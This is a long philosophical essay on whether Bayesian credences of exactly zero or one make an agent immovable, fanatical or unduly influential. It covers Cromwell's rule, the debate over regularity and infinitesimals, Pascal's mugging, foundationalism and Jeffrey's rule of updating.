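# Credences of zero and one: whether dogmatic priors make an agent fanatical and influential

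## How a Bayesian agent updates, and why zero and one never move

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how those degrees should change with evidence. If an agent gives a claim probability 0 or 1 and updates by the standard Bayesian rule, ordinary evidence will never change that probability. Such an agent seems prone to fanaticism, and there is also a worry that it will get its way more often than its accuracy warrants because it never yields. The result about updating doesn't settle whether either concern is correct.

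### Credences and how they change

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Philosophers often define it through betting. In the simplest version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim finds it acceptable to pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true. The British statistician Dennis Lindley preferred to use an urn. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley 1980), the agent is offered a prize if the claim is true, or the same prize if a ball drawn at random from the urn is white. The agent's credence is the share of white balls at which it no longer cares which gamble it gets. On this reading, an extreme credence, meaning exactly 0 or exactly 1, is drastic. An agent with credence 1 that its train will arrive on time would not trade a gamble on the train for a draw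 from an urn with a million white balls and one black.

The agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before the evidence in question arrives. When it learns some evidence E, and nothing else, it conditionalizes: its new credence in a hypothesis H is its old credence in H given E, written P(H | E), where

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

To update on E, the agent sets its credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The encyclopedia's example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun deflecting starlight, as Einstein's general relativity entailed. Suppose, for illustration, that an astronomer had given credence 0.1 to relativity, 0.1 to deflection without relativity, and 0.8 to no deflection. After the observation, the 0.8 drops to 0 and the other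 credences are multiplied by five, so relativity rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A colleague who started with credence 0 in relativity would stay at 0, because multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

For comparing two hypotheses there is a handier form. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the formula above, states that P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Write it once for H and once for a rival R, divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels:

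P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Only the likelihood ratio reflects the new evidence; the old odds are what the agent started with. Two agents who agree about the likelihood ratio can therefore still end up far apart if their old odds were very different.

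### Why 0 and 1 stay put

Take any evidence E with P(E) above 0.

If P(H) = 0, then P(H and E) = 0, since a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. So P(H | E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

If P(H) = 1, then P(not H) = 0, so by the previous line P(not H | E) = 0 and P(H | E) = 1.

The new credence is still zero or one, so the same argument applies to every later piece of evidence. The proof holds however strong the evidence is, and whether or not H is true.

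Evidence can quickly move an agent who is very sure of a claim, but not one with credence 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.999999 in a claim, which is odds of 999,999 to 1 over the rival. It then makes two observations, each 1,000 times more probable if the rival is true, and independent of each other given either hypothesis. The first cuts the odds to about 1,000 to 1, a credence of 0.999. The second brings the odds to about 1 to 1 and the credence to almost exactly one half. For an agent with credence 1, the odds against the rival are 1 to 0, and multiplying the zero by 1,000 leaves it at zero, so neither observation changes the agent's credence. The table extends this calculation and adds an agent whose doubt is one part in a trillion.

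| Observations made | Prior 0.999999 | Prior 0.999999999999 | Prior 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999999 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999999 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the world only ever supplies two such observations (the middle column), the agent with the trillion-to-one prior ends its life at 0.999999 and probably acts just as the certain agent does. This agent can update and the certain agent can't, but how much that matters in practice depends on how much evidence turns up. We can call a prior dogmatic if no evidence the agent will actually meet can shift it enough to change what the agent does. Extreme credences are clearly not the only source of dogmatic priors.

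Taking logarithms of the odds turns multiplication into addition. In base 10, a credence of 0.999999 has log odds of about 6, and each observation in the example subtracts 3. Credences of 1 and 0 have log odds of plus and minus infinity, so no finite number of finite steps leads away from either. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the related point that an agent that starts short of infinite certainty will not reach it after finitely many observations of finite strength. On this picture, an agent that is certain about a hypothesis must have been certain in its prior.

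However, conditionalization also creates certainties of its own. On learning E, the agent sets its credence in E to 1, and by the proof above, further conditionalizing can never lower it. For example, an agent that sees a coin land tails drops its credence that the coin has two heads to 0. If the agent misread the toss, even a thousand heads in a row will not raise that credence, because the agent remains certain that it saw a tail. So the theorem applies to laboratory readings and remembered facts as well as to creeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replacement rules that avoid creating such certainties or allow an agent to withdraw them.

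The proof also requires P(E) to be above 0. If the agent gave the evidence credence 0, the formula for P(H | E) becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A dogmatic agent can face this case, because if it is certain of H and H logically excludes E, it must also give E credence 0. If E happens anyway, the rule doesn't specify what the agent should believe next, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays certain of H. The guarantee therefore covers any amount of evidence that H makes extremely improbable, but not evidence that H makes impossible. In practice, an agent can usually avoid this problem by allowing for error or fraud in whatever it is shown, so that even the most damning report has positive probability.

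Lindley shows that if an agent gives a model a probability of 1 − ε, treating the model as certain changes any of the agent's other probabilities by less than 2ε, which is negligible when ε is one in a million. Rounding up to 1 is therefore a sensible shortcut, which helps explain why anyone would tolerate a credence of 1. The shortcut does no harm until data suggest that the model is false. An agent that was only rounding can then go back to 1 − ε, but an agent whose credence really is 1 has no other figure to go back to.

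### Cromwell's rule

Lindley thought it "unreasonably rigid" for an agent to resist all possible evidence in this way, but noticed that the usual Bayesian axioms allow it. He therefore proposed an extra requirement, which he called Cromwell's rule. If a quantity can take only finitely many values, the agent should give none of them probability zero. For a continuous quantity, where a single exact value normally has probability zero, he asked instead that the probability density never be zero. The name comes from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650, urging it not to support the return of Charles II. *Cromwell's Law*, a page from the Cambridge public-education project Understanding Uncertainty, quotes his appeal to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

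Lindley's best-known illustration is about the moon. In a passage from *Making Decisions*, reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, he advises the reader to leave a little probability, even if only one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change the reader's mind. With a prior of one in a million, as in the example above, two samples that each favour cheese by 1,000 to 1 would bring the reader to even odds.

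Lindley exempted logic from his rule against probabilities of 0 and 1. A long and accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of pi, and he saw nothing wrong with giving that digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. Arbital notes that some people would extend the rule to logical facts. Philosophers use the term regularity for the requirement that a rational agent give every contingent claim a credence above 0. That requirement is disputed, and Lindley's rule is better read as advice from a working statistician than as a theorem.

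Avoiding priors of zero is harder than it looks, because a model can contain them without stating them. Lindley imagines a scientist who treats a string of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. This model gives every finite string a positive probability, but it gives a prior of zero to every chance other than one half. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist therefore still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. Treating the chance as unknown fixes this, but the new model still predicts about one half on a strictly alternating string, even though the pattern is obvious. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can handle alternation, but not a string that repeats 011. Each fix removes one prior of zero and leaves others in place. Lindley recommends using a simple model with a probability near one and being prepared to drop it when the data look wrong.

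The scientist also won't notice the problem by considering in advance how well calibrated it will be. Lindley cites a theorem of the statistician Philip Dawid that every Bayesian assigns probability one to being calibrated, which means that 70 per cent of the claims it gives a probability of 70 per cent turn out true. This holds even for the scientist who learns nothing from a long run of zeros, because that scientist considers such a run very unlikely. A second scientist with a different prior could see the problem at once.

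### From certainty to fanaticism to influence

The suspicion that dogmatic agents are dangerous depends on three claims: extreme credence makes a belief immovable, immovable belief produces fanatical commitment, and fanatical commitment brings influence out of proportion to accuracy. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other two are true.

A credence of zero or one is immovable only if the agent updates by conditionalizing, and only on evidence to which it had given nonzero probability. People forget things, retract evidence and change their minds without conditionalizing, and it is an open question how closely any actual agent, human or artificial, fits this model. A belief can also be immovable for all practical purposes without being certain, as the table above shows.

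The step from immovable belief to fanatical commitment is much less secure. By fanatical commitment I'd be tempted to mean

 pursuit of a goal or doctrine at almost any cost, with no interest in evidence against it. Certainty does supply part of this. Suppose an agent stands to gain one dollar if a claim is true and to lose some larger stake if it is false. With credence 0.999999, and caring only about expected money, it will risk up to $999,999. With credence 1 it will risk any sum whatever, because it gives the loss no weight. It also has no reason to pay for evidence about the claim, since it expects none to change its mind. Lindley observes that when one scientist denies with certainty what another thinks possible, no critical experiment can settle the matter between them.

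Certainty only leads an agent to disregard the harm it would suffer if it were wrong. An agent that is certain a bridge will hold still has no reason to pay a fortune to cross it, because the toll is due whether or not the bridge holds. A fanatic also needs a goal that it values above nearly everything else, and a credence does not contain a goal. Most people are as sure that seven is a prime number as they are of anything, but that belief does not make them fanatical. An agent could also accept ruinous losses for a cause that it thinks is only fairly likely to succeed.

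Decision theorists also use "fanaticism" to mean letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide a choice. An agent with a credence of 0 in a possibility can't be fanatical about it in this sense, because the agent ignores that possibility however large the payoff.

Whether certainty gives an agent disproportionate influence depends on what influence means and which agents are compared. An agent that becomes rich by being certain and correct may have gained no more than its accuracy deserves. It should be compared with an equally accurate agent that remains open to evidence.

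Influence can mean a share of resources, such as money, computing power, territory or anything else that lets an agent act. False certainty can drive an agent to act, but it can also ruin the agent, because one willing to risk everything on a claim can lose everything when the claim fails. Influence can also mean how far a group's decision shifts with one member's view. A committee member who refuses to change position may have a lot of influence if the committee needs unanimity, and very little if a majority can outvote them. Finally, influence can mean an effect on what others believe. This requires no wealth or vote, only listeners who move towards the agent's view while the agent keeps it fixed. A penniless preacher with a large following has only this last kind of influence, while a shareholder with a veto whom no colleague believes has influence only over the joint decision.

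## Whether a rational agent may assign probability zero or one

Certainty about a creed looks like a vice, but few people would fault an agent for being certain of its own existence. Regularity, the requirement that every possible claim get a credence above 0, would settle most such cases, but much depends on what "possible" means. Hájek considers several readings in his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*. On a logical reading, the agent must give some credence to "Clinton is the number 17", which is obviously false but breaks no law of logic. On a metaphysical reading, which covers every way the world could have been, the agent must give some credence to there being no thinking things, even though it is one. The most plausible version covers only live possibilities, meaning claims that the agent isn't already certain are false.

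That version also avoids a clash with conditionalization, the standard updating rule. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, points out that conditionalization makes an agent certain of whatever it learns, which conflicts with a demand for doubt about every contingent fact. He adds that such a demand would make an omniscient God irrational. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, notes that the clash disappears if learning something makes the alternatives stop being live. But a believer for whom the falsity of the creed is not a live possibility also satisfies the live-possibility version of regularity. To criticise that believer, one has to argue about which possibilities ought to be live, and this version of regularity doesn't cover that.

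### Bets, open-mindedness and log odds

The oldest argument for regularity is about betting. The usual argument for obeying the probability axioms is that an agent who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony each proposed a stronger condition, now called strict coherence. Hacking reports in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* that Kemeny called it strict fairness and Shimony called it coherence. An agent violates strict coherence if it would accept bets on which it might lose and can at best break even. Suppose an agent has credence 0 that it will rain, without ruling rain out. Its fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is $0, so it should consider it fair to give such a ticket away. If it rains, the agent loses a dollar, and if it stays dry, the agent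 gains nothing.

Easwaran replies that the argument for regularity only works if the agent accepts bets at a price exactly equal to its credence. Suppose we assume only that an agent accepts bets at prices strictly better than that. The ordinary Dutch book still works, because the bookmaker can improve every price slightly and still guarantee the agent a loss. But the argument for regularity fails, because the bookmaker can't improve on $0 without giving the agent a chance to win. At $0 the expected gain is exactly zero, and the agent can decline because it might lose and can't win. This seems right, since there is no reason why an agent must settle ties by expected money alone.

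The philosopher Timothy Williamson describes a harsher bet. An agent with credence 1 in a claim should accept a penny in exchange for agreeing to be tortured if the claim is false. The agent expects to gain from this bet, so the tie-breaking reply doesn't help. However, Easwaran observes that if the torture is only finitely bad, an agent with a credence close enough to 1 should also take the penny. So whatever is wrong with the bet isn't peculiar to certainty.

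In 1980, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms appealed to open-mindedness instead. Lewis thought it plainly unreasonable that no evidence could change a credence of zero. He also wanted an agent to be able to update on anything it might learn, including evidence it had given a credence of zero, for which the usual updating formula is undefined.

One can avoid the second worry, and weaken the first, by taking conditional probabilities as basic, as Karl Popper did, instead of defining them as ratios. They need only agree with the ratios wherever the ratios exist. If an infinitely fine dart lands at random on a line from 0 to 1, the chance that it lands exactly on 1/4 is 0, and so is the chance that it lands exactly on 3/4. But given that it landed on one of those two points, as Hájek says, the probability that it was 1/4 is surely a half. An agent that learned the dart had landed on one of them would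 raise its credence in 1/4 from 0 to 0.5.

Easwaran turns this into a dilemma for Lewis and Skyrms. If an agent can learn claims to which it gave credence 0, then a credence of 0 isn't permanent. If it can't, then there may be no evidence that should have changed its credence, and keeping it at 0 isn't stubborn. This works as an answer to the universal rule, but it doesn't defend the astronomer with credence 0 in general relativity, who couldn't be moved by the eclipse observations despite having given them positive credence beforehand. Lewis's complaint therefore still applies fully wherever ordinary evidence bears on a claim, as it does for most creeds and scientific theories.

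Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, went further than Lewis and argued in an essay that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer. He used the log-odds scale, on which certainty is at infinity, as far from 0.99999 as from 0.5. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes as much evidence as moving from 0.5 to 0.91, though the first gap looks negligible on the ordinary scale. Yudkowsky applied his conclusion to arithmetic too, where Lindley had allowed certainty.

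Readers objected that probability theory needs 0 and 1. The probabilities of all the ways a die can land must add up to 1, and "this toss lands both heads and tails" must have probability 0. The objection is mathematically correct. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was giving advice about what to put in a human or artificial agent's prior, and on that reading he and his critics hardly disagree. But the log-odds argument doesn't add much to the advice. Any scale that turns updating into addition will put credences that no evidence can change infinitely far away, and this doesn't settle whether an agent may start out certain.

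### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

The dart is also the standard case against regularity. Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities* opens with a version from the mathematicians Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg. No positive real number can be the chance of hitting a given point, yet a chance of zero seems to mean that the dart can't hit it. The first claim can be proved with strips around the midpoint of the line. A strip of width 1/n has probability 1/n, and the midpoint lies inside every such strip, so the probability of hitting it can't exceed 1/n for any n. The only non-negative real number that small is 0. The same argument applies to every other point, so wherever the dart lands, something with probability 0 will have happened.

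The problem remains even if probability isn't spread evenly. Hájek proves that any real-valued assignment leaves uncountably many points on a line without a positive probability, either because they have probability 0 or because they are assigned no probability. Among possibilities that exclude one another, at most two can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and in general at most n can have 1/n or more. So for each n, the possibilities with a probability of at least 1/n form a finite list. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so every possibility with a positive probability is on one of these lists. The lists can be combined and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a line has too many points to number that way.

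To avoid the objection that real darts have blunt tips, Easwaran also uses the example of a physical constant's exact value. Measurement narrows the constant to a range, which can be divided into any number of about equally probable intervals, so the probability of any exact value must be less than 1/n for every n. Yet a physicist can hardly call all of those values impossible.

Lewis and Skyrms knew about this problem and proposed letting credences take infinitesimal values. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson had constructed the hyperreal numbers, which include all the real numbers and obey the same basic arithmetic, but also contain positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. With these numbers, the dart can have a positive, infinitesimal probability of hitting each point.

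Williamson's counterexample, which Easwaran sets out, uses two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever. The first coin's tosses start at second 1 and the second coin's at second 2. A is the claim that the first coin always lands heads, A* is the claim that it lands heads on every toss after its first, and B is the claim that the second coin always lands heads.

1. A is true just when the first toss lands heads and A* is true. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = ½ × P(A*).
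2. A* and B concern fair coins tossed at exactly the same moments, so P(A*) = P(B).
3. A and B each concern a whole endless series of fair tosses, and it shouldn't matter that one series starts a second later, so P(B) = P(A).
4. Putting these together, P(A) = ½ × P(A), and therefore P(A) = 0.

The proof uses only simple arithmetic, which works the same way for the hyperreals as for the real numbers. It therefore rules out an infinitesimal value as well as a positive real one.

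A defender of regularity has to reject one of the two equalities in steps 2 and 3. Howson (2017) argues in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* that regularity is unharmed and that the false assumption is that an endless series of tosses keeps its probabilities when it shifts along by one. The defender can add that the resulting asymmetry is infinitesimal, so no experiment could detect it. This position is consistent, but it implies that two physically identical processes differ in probability merely because they begin at different times. Easwaran would rather say that A* and B have the same numerical probability, zero, but cannot be compared more finely than that, so neither is more likely and they are not exactly as likely as each other either.

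Adding infinitesimals does not always make it possible to give every possibility a positive probability. Hájek describes an arms race in which the friend of regularity adds more numbers and the opponent answers with more possibilities, such as a dart thrown at a line of hyperreal points. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, proved that the opponent can always win if the set of available values is fixed in advance. If the possibilities are arranged in some order, the set of those before a given possibility grows as one moves along the order. If each possibility has a positive probability, each larger set must have a strictly larger probability. The agent thus needs at least as many values as there are possibilities, and there is always a set of possibilities too big for the values it has. Choosing a new number system for each problem would avoid the result, but Hájek doubts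 that anyone could then state general axioms of probability. Mancosu and Massas credit recent infinitesimal theories with reviving hopes for regularity.

A different objection is that no agent could have a hyperreal credence. Hájek has called infinitesimal probabilities ineffable, because we can't say which of the infinitely many infinitesimals a given claim gets. Easwaran argues more precisely that an agent's credences depend on physical facts, which real numbers seem to describe completely. But any function from real numbers to particular infinitesimals would be so complicated that standard set theory can't prove it exists without the axiom of choice, which guarantees that some mathematical objects exist without saying how to construct them. It is hard to believe that an agent's credences depend on its brain through such a complicated function. The argument assumes that physical quantities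 aren't hyperreal, and Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted regularity conclusively.

Another of his observations matters more for the worry about dogmatism. Suppose an agent gives a claim an infinitesimal credence and then learns something to which it had given an ordinary positive credence. Its new credence in the claim can be at most the old one divided by that positive number, which is still infinitesimal. So an agent with infinitesimal credences satisfies regularity but is exactly as stubborn in the face of ordinary evidence as an agent with credences of zero, and it lacks the open-mindedness that motivated regularity.

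Rejecting regularity also creates problems. If possible and impossible claims can both have credence 0, something other than that number must distinguish them. Easwaran suggests using the agent's set of live possibilities or its conditional credences. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, presents a counterexample to proposals of this kind, which correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but get other cases wrong. Credences of 0 also cause problems for choice. Hájek compares receiving nothing with receiving a million dollars if the dart hits exactly 1/2. Both options have an expected value of zero, although the second could turn out better and cannot turn out worse. He concludes that expected utility theory, as people usually understand it, needs repair.

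Still, the zeros that an agent must assign in infinite cases are harmless. A physicist who gives credence 0 to each exact value of a constant, but positive credence to every interval, can learn the constant to as many decimal places as the instruments allow. Lindley's version of the rule already permits these credences. A physicist who gives credence 0 to a whole interval can't learn that the constant lies there, however good the instruments are. Lewis's complaint applies only to this second physicist, and the dart example doesn't justify giving an interval credence 0.

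### The price of never ruling anything out

Even if the dart example doesn't justify assigning zero to an ordinary hypothesis, the following case might. A stranger asks for the agent's wallet, whose contents are worth one unit of good, and promises in exchange to use powers from outside known physics to bring about 10^30 units. The agent thinks this is nonsense, but it has resolved never to assign zero, so it gives the promise a credence of 10^-20. The promise is then worth 10^10 units in expectation, so the agent hands over the wallet.

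Yudkowsky named this case Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite bliss makes it worth betting on God. More scepticism doesn't help by itself. At a credence of 10^-26 the promise is still worth 10,000 wallets, and the mugger can respond to a lower credence by promising more. Besides a positive credence, the case requires that utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, has no upper limit, and that the agent's credence doesn't fall as fast as the promise grows. An agent that meets these conditions and maximizes expected utility is prone to tiny-probability fanaticism. But it is not fanatically committed to anything, and may be willing to hear evidence against the mugger.

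An agent who assigns a credence of exactly zero to the mugger's promise will ignore it. This holds even if the mugger promises an infinite good, which would outweigh every alternative at any positive real credence.

The agent can also let its prior shrink as the stakes grow. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a rationale: very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a huge number of others, so any given agent should think it correspondingly improbable that it is in that position. The expected value is finite only if the prior shrinks fast enough. Suppose the agent faces possible payoffs of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with the credence in a payoff of N proportional to 1/N. Each payoff then adds the same amount to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the credences are instead proportional to 1/N², each contribution is a tenth of the one before, and the total is finite.

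Both changes to the prior can be criticised as motivated reasoning, since the agent picks its beliefs by looking at the choices they would lead to. A defender can point to Occam's razor. An agent that considered all sequences of coin tosses equally probable would still give tails a probability of one half after seeing 99 heads in a row. To learn anything from experience, it needs some prior preference for simple patterns, and experience can't justify that preference without circularity. This is a reasonable defence of a prior that makes enormous stakes improbable, but a poor defence of assigning them probability zero, because Occam's razor only makes complicated hypotheses improbable.

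Bounding an agent's utility leaves its credences unchanged. If no outcome can be worth more than, say, a million units, the mugger's promise is worth at most 10^-14 in expectation, whatever figure he names. The drawback is that an agent already near its upper limit will turn down a vast improvement to avoid a tiny risk, because it has hardly any utility left to gain.

The last remedy is to keep the tiny credence but ignore it when choosing. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that for any gamble there is some small probability below which a rational agent need not consider an outcome, and Bradley Monton defends a similar policy that lets agents set their own thresholds. Sensible people behave in roughly this way, but what the policy recommends depends on how the agent divides up the outcomes. In a fair lottery with 10^16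 tickets, each ticket wins with probability 10^-16, so an agent that ignores everything below 10^-15 would ignore every possible result, even though one ticket must win. The agent needs a rule for grouping outcomes before it applies the threshold, and there is no obvious rule. The threshold also looks arbitrary.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that some such awkwardness is unavoidable. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years, with 99.9% of the previous chance of success. That is a good trade, and so is the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 such trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and will almost certainly die today. Someone who thinks every swap, and therefore the whole series, is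 an improvement is reckless. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they reject an enormous gain to avoid a trivial extra risk. The remaining option is to give up the transitivity of "better than" and say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities are both ways of being timid. A special prior doesn't answer the dilemma, because the example stipulates the probabilities; an agent with such a prior is only betting that it will never get an offer like the devil's. Hayden Wilkinson takes the reckless side, arguing that rejecting tiny-probability fanaticism is worse than accepting it. For instance, if value has an upper limit, then how much a new benefit counts depends on how much good the world already contains, including in places and times that nobody can affect. An agent could then need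 to study the happiness of the ancient Egyptians before choosing between two charities. That is strange, but so is trading a year of life for almost certain death, and it isn't clear that Wilkinson's side has the less strange consequences. Accepting fanaticism also wouldn't necessarily mean paying the mugger, because an agent looking for tiny chances of enormous value can probably find better ones than a stranger's promise.

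The remedies lead to very different results if the mugger is telling the truth. Suppose he gives independent demonstrations, each 1,000 times more probable if he has the powers than if he doesn't. The agent gave these demonstrations some positive probability beforehand, because they could be conjuring tricks, so the ordinary updating rule applies. The table uses a starting credence of 10^-20 except where the remedy changes it.

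| Remedy | Credence at the start | Credence after seven demonstrations | When the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^-20 | 0.91 | At once |
| Credence zero | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Prior of 1/N² for a payoff of N | 10^-60 | 10^-39 | After the eleventh |
| Utility capped at a million units | 10^-20 | 0.91 | After the fifth |
| Ignore probabilities below 10^-15 | 10^-20 | 0.91 | After the second |

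Only the agent with credence zero learns nothing. The agents with a cap or a threshold update just as an agent with no remedy would, and differ only in how they use the result. The agent with the shrinking prior needs far more evidence, but twenty demonstrations would bring it to even odds.

A steeper prior can remove most of that advantage. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that experience might give someone a bell-shaped prior for the value of their actions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The tails of this prior fall so quickly that, by the same arithmetic, it would take about 7 × 10^58 of the mugger's demonstrations to make a payoff of 10^30 as credible as an ordinary one. Karnofsky also considered a log-normal prior, which has much fatter tails, and with that prior a few hundred demonstrations would be enough. Neither prior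 gives a credence of zero to any interval of payoffs within its range, but no agent will live long enough to see 10^58 demonstrations, so with the bell-shaped prior the mugger's honesty would not change what the agent does.

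## Foundations, axioms and which certainties can be revised

An agent that starts with no credences of zero or one will soon acquire some from its observations. The traditional argument that reasoning has to start somewhere is about justification rather than probability, and it supports less certainty than one might expect.

### The regress argument

Foundationalism holds that justified beliefs rest on basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. The main argument for it goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates it with someone who expects Fred to die soon because Fred has a serious cancer, but who believes in the cancer only on a hunch. The hunch doesn't justify the belief about the cancer, so that belief can't justify the one about Fred's death. More generally, an inference justifies its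 conclusion only if its premises are already justified. If every premise needed support from another, the chain would have to go on forever or return to its starting point. Foundationalists argue that no finite mind can complete an endless chain and that no belief can support itself through a circle. So if anyone has a justified belief, some beliefs must be basic.

This is an argument by elimination, and both eliminated options have defenders. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with everything else the agent believes, rather than by a chain of reasons, so no belief has to come first. Infinitists such as Peter Klein accept an endless chain. People arguably have infinitely many justified beliefs already (that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on), so perhaps they can always produce another reason. *The Structure of Justification* argues that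 both views have difficulty connecting justification to truth, because a delusion can be perfectly coherent and a deluded person may never run out of reasons.

Even if the regress argument works, it shows only that some beliefs don't need support, not that nothing could undermine them. Descartes wanted basic beliefs that were also infallible, meaning that holding the belief guarantees its truth. "I exist" and "I have at least one belief" pass this test, but very few other beliefs about contingent matters do. A. J. Ayer argued that whenever a belief and the fact it concerns are distinct states of affairs, the belief could occur without the fact. The test also counts too many beliefs as infallible, because a mathematical theorem cannot be false, so even a lucky guess at a theorem passes.

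Foundationalists therefore often don't require basic beliefs to be certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their views into strong, modest and weak. On a modest view, seeing a cup on the table can justify believing it is there without further argument, but learning that the room is full of holograms can remove that justification. An agent might first give the cup's presence a credence of 0.98, then lower it to 0.2 after learning about the holograms. Even the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who counted belief in God as basic, allowed that an argument or experience could defeat a basic belief.

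Only infallible foundations require a credence of 1. An agent can also be dogmatic without foundations, because a coherentist can protect a favourite belief indefinitely by adjusting their other beliefs.

### Observations as foundations

Conditionalization is a strict form of foundationalism. The agent takes its observation E as permanently certain, without inferring it from anything else, and updates every other credence to fit E. To do this, it uses the credences P(H | E) from its prior, which acts as a second foundation.

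Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* separates this doctrine into five assumptions:

1. A rational agent's credences change over time.
2. At any one time, they obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give the agent reason to change them.
4. The agent gives each observation a credence of 1.
5. The agent's credences conditional on the observation stay as they were. This is known as rigidity.

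Demski calls the five assumptions together "dogmatic probabilism", following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The name refers to how an agent learns, and someone can accept all five while having a very open-minded prior.

The fourth assumption is demanding because, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, it treats the agent's cognitive system as perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world, so that the agent updates on E if and only if E is true. Eyes and thermometers are not that reliable. The usual solution is to give a credence of 1 only to "the cloth looked green to me", and not to "the cloth is green".

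C. I. Lewis, a philosopher of an earlier generation than David Lewis, thought that some retreat of this kind had to succeed. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) he wrote that "if anything is to be probable then something must be certain". A claim is probable relative to some evidence. If that evidence is only probable, it must be probable relative to further evidence, and Lewis believed that this regress had to end in the certainties of immediate experience.

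Contrary to Lewis, uncertain evidence doesn't by itself make probabilities collapse. Suppose that each claim in a chain has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim is true and 0.2 if it's false. The probability of each claim is then 0.2 plus 0.7 times the probability of the next. If the claim ten steps down changes from certainly true to certainly false, the probability of the first claim falls by 0.7^10, which is less than 0.03. If the chain never ends, every claim has a probability of exactly 2/3. Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have studied chains like this, in which the influence of the foundation fades with distance. Lewis could still ask where the 0.9 and the 0.2 come from.

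### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey answered Lewis that it is "probabilities all the way down". His reason was that an agent often has no suitable proposition to conditionalize on. *Superconditioning* (2024) explains that the agent's stock of propositions must include one that fully captures what it has learned. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may come away thinking that it's probably green, but it is hard to say exactly what they are certain of.

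Demski presents this as a dialogue in which a defender of conditionalization keeps changing which evidence is supposed to be certain. The defender first proposes the experience of looking at the cloth, then the light hitting the retina, then the response of individual cells in the eye, then the signal leaving the eye. Jeffrey replies each time that the viewer has no detailed knowledge of the proposed evidence, or that the signal is noisy and already processed. "I had some experience" is safe enough to treat as certain, but conditionalizing on it wouldn't explain why the viewer now thinks the cloth is green.

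Jeffrey's rule skips the search for a certain proposition. The experience shifts the agent's credences over a set of alternatives D1, D2 and so on, exactly one of which is true, and the agent carries the shift over to everything else. If P is the old credence function and Q is the new one,

Q(H) = P(H | D1) × Q(D1) + P(H | D2) × Q(D2) + …

Take a shopkeeper who wonders whether the cloth will sell tomorrow and glances at it by candlelight.

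| Colour | Credence before the glance | Credence after the glance | Credence in a sale, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before the glance, the shopkeeper's credence in a sale is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 that conditionalizing on "green" would have given. The next morning, daylight shows that the cloth is violet. A shopkeeper who used Jeffrey's rule can raise the credence in violet from 0.05 to 0.99, which raises the credence in a sale to about 0.80. But one who conditionalized on "green" has a credence of 0 in violet, so the standard rule gives no way to update on it.

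Conditionalization is the special case in which one alternative gets a credence of 1, so Jeffrey's rule allows certainty without requiring it. But the rule doesn't revise certainties the agent already has. If P(H) is 0, then every P(H | D) in the formula is 0 (for any D with positive credence), and so Q(H) is 0. An agent that is certain of a creed can therefore follow Jeffrey's rule for its entire life and remain certain of it.

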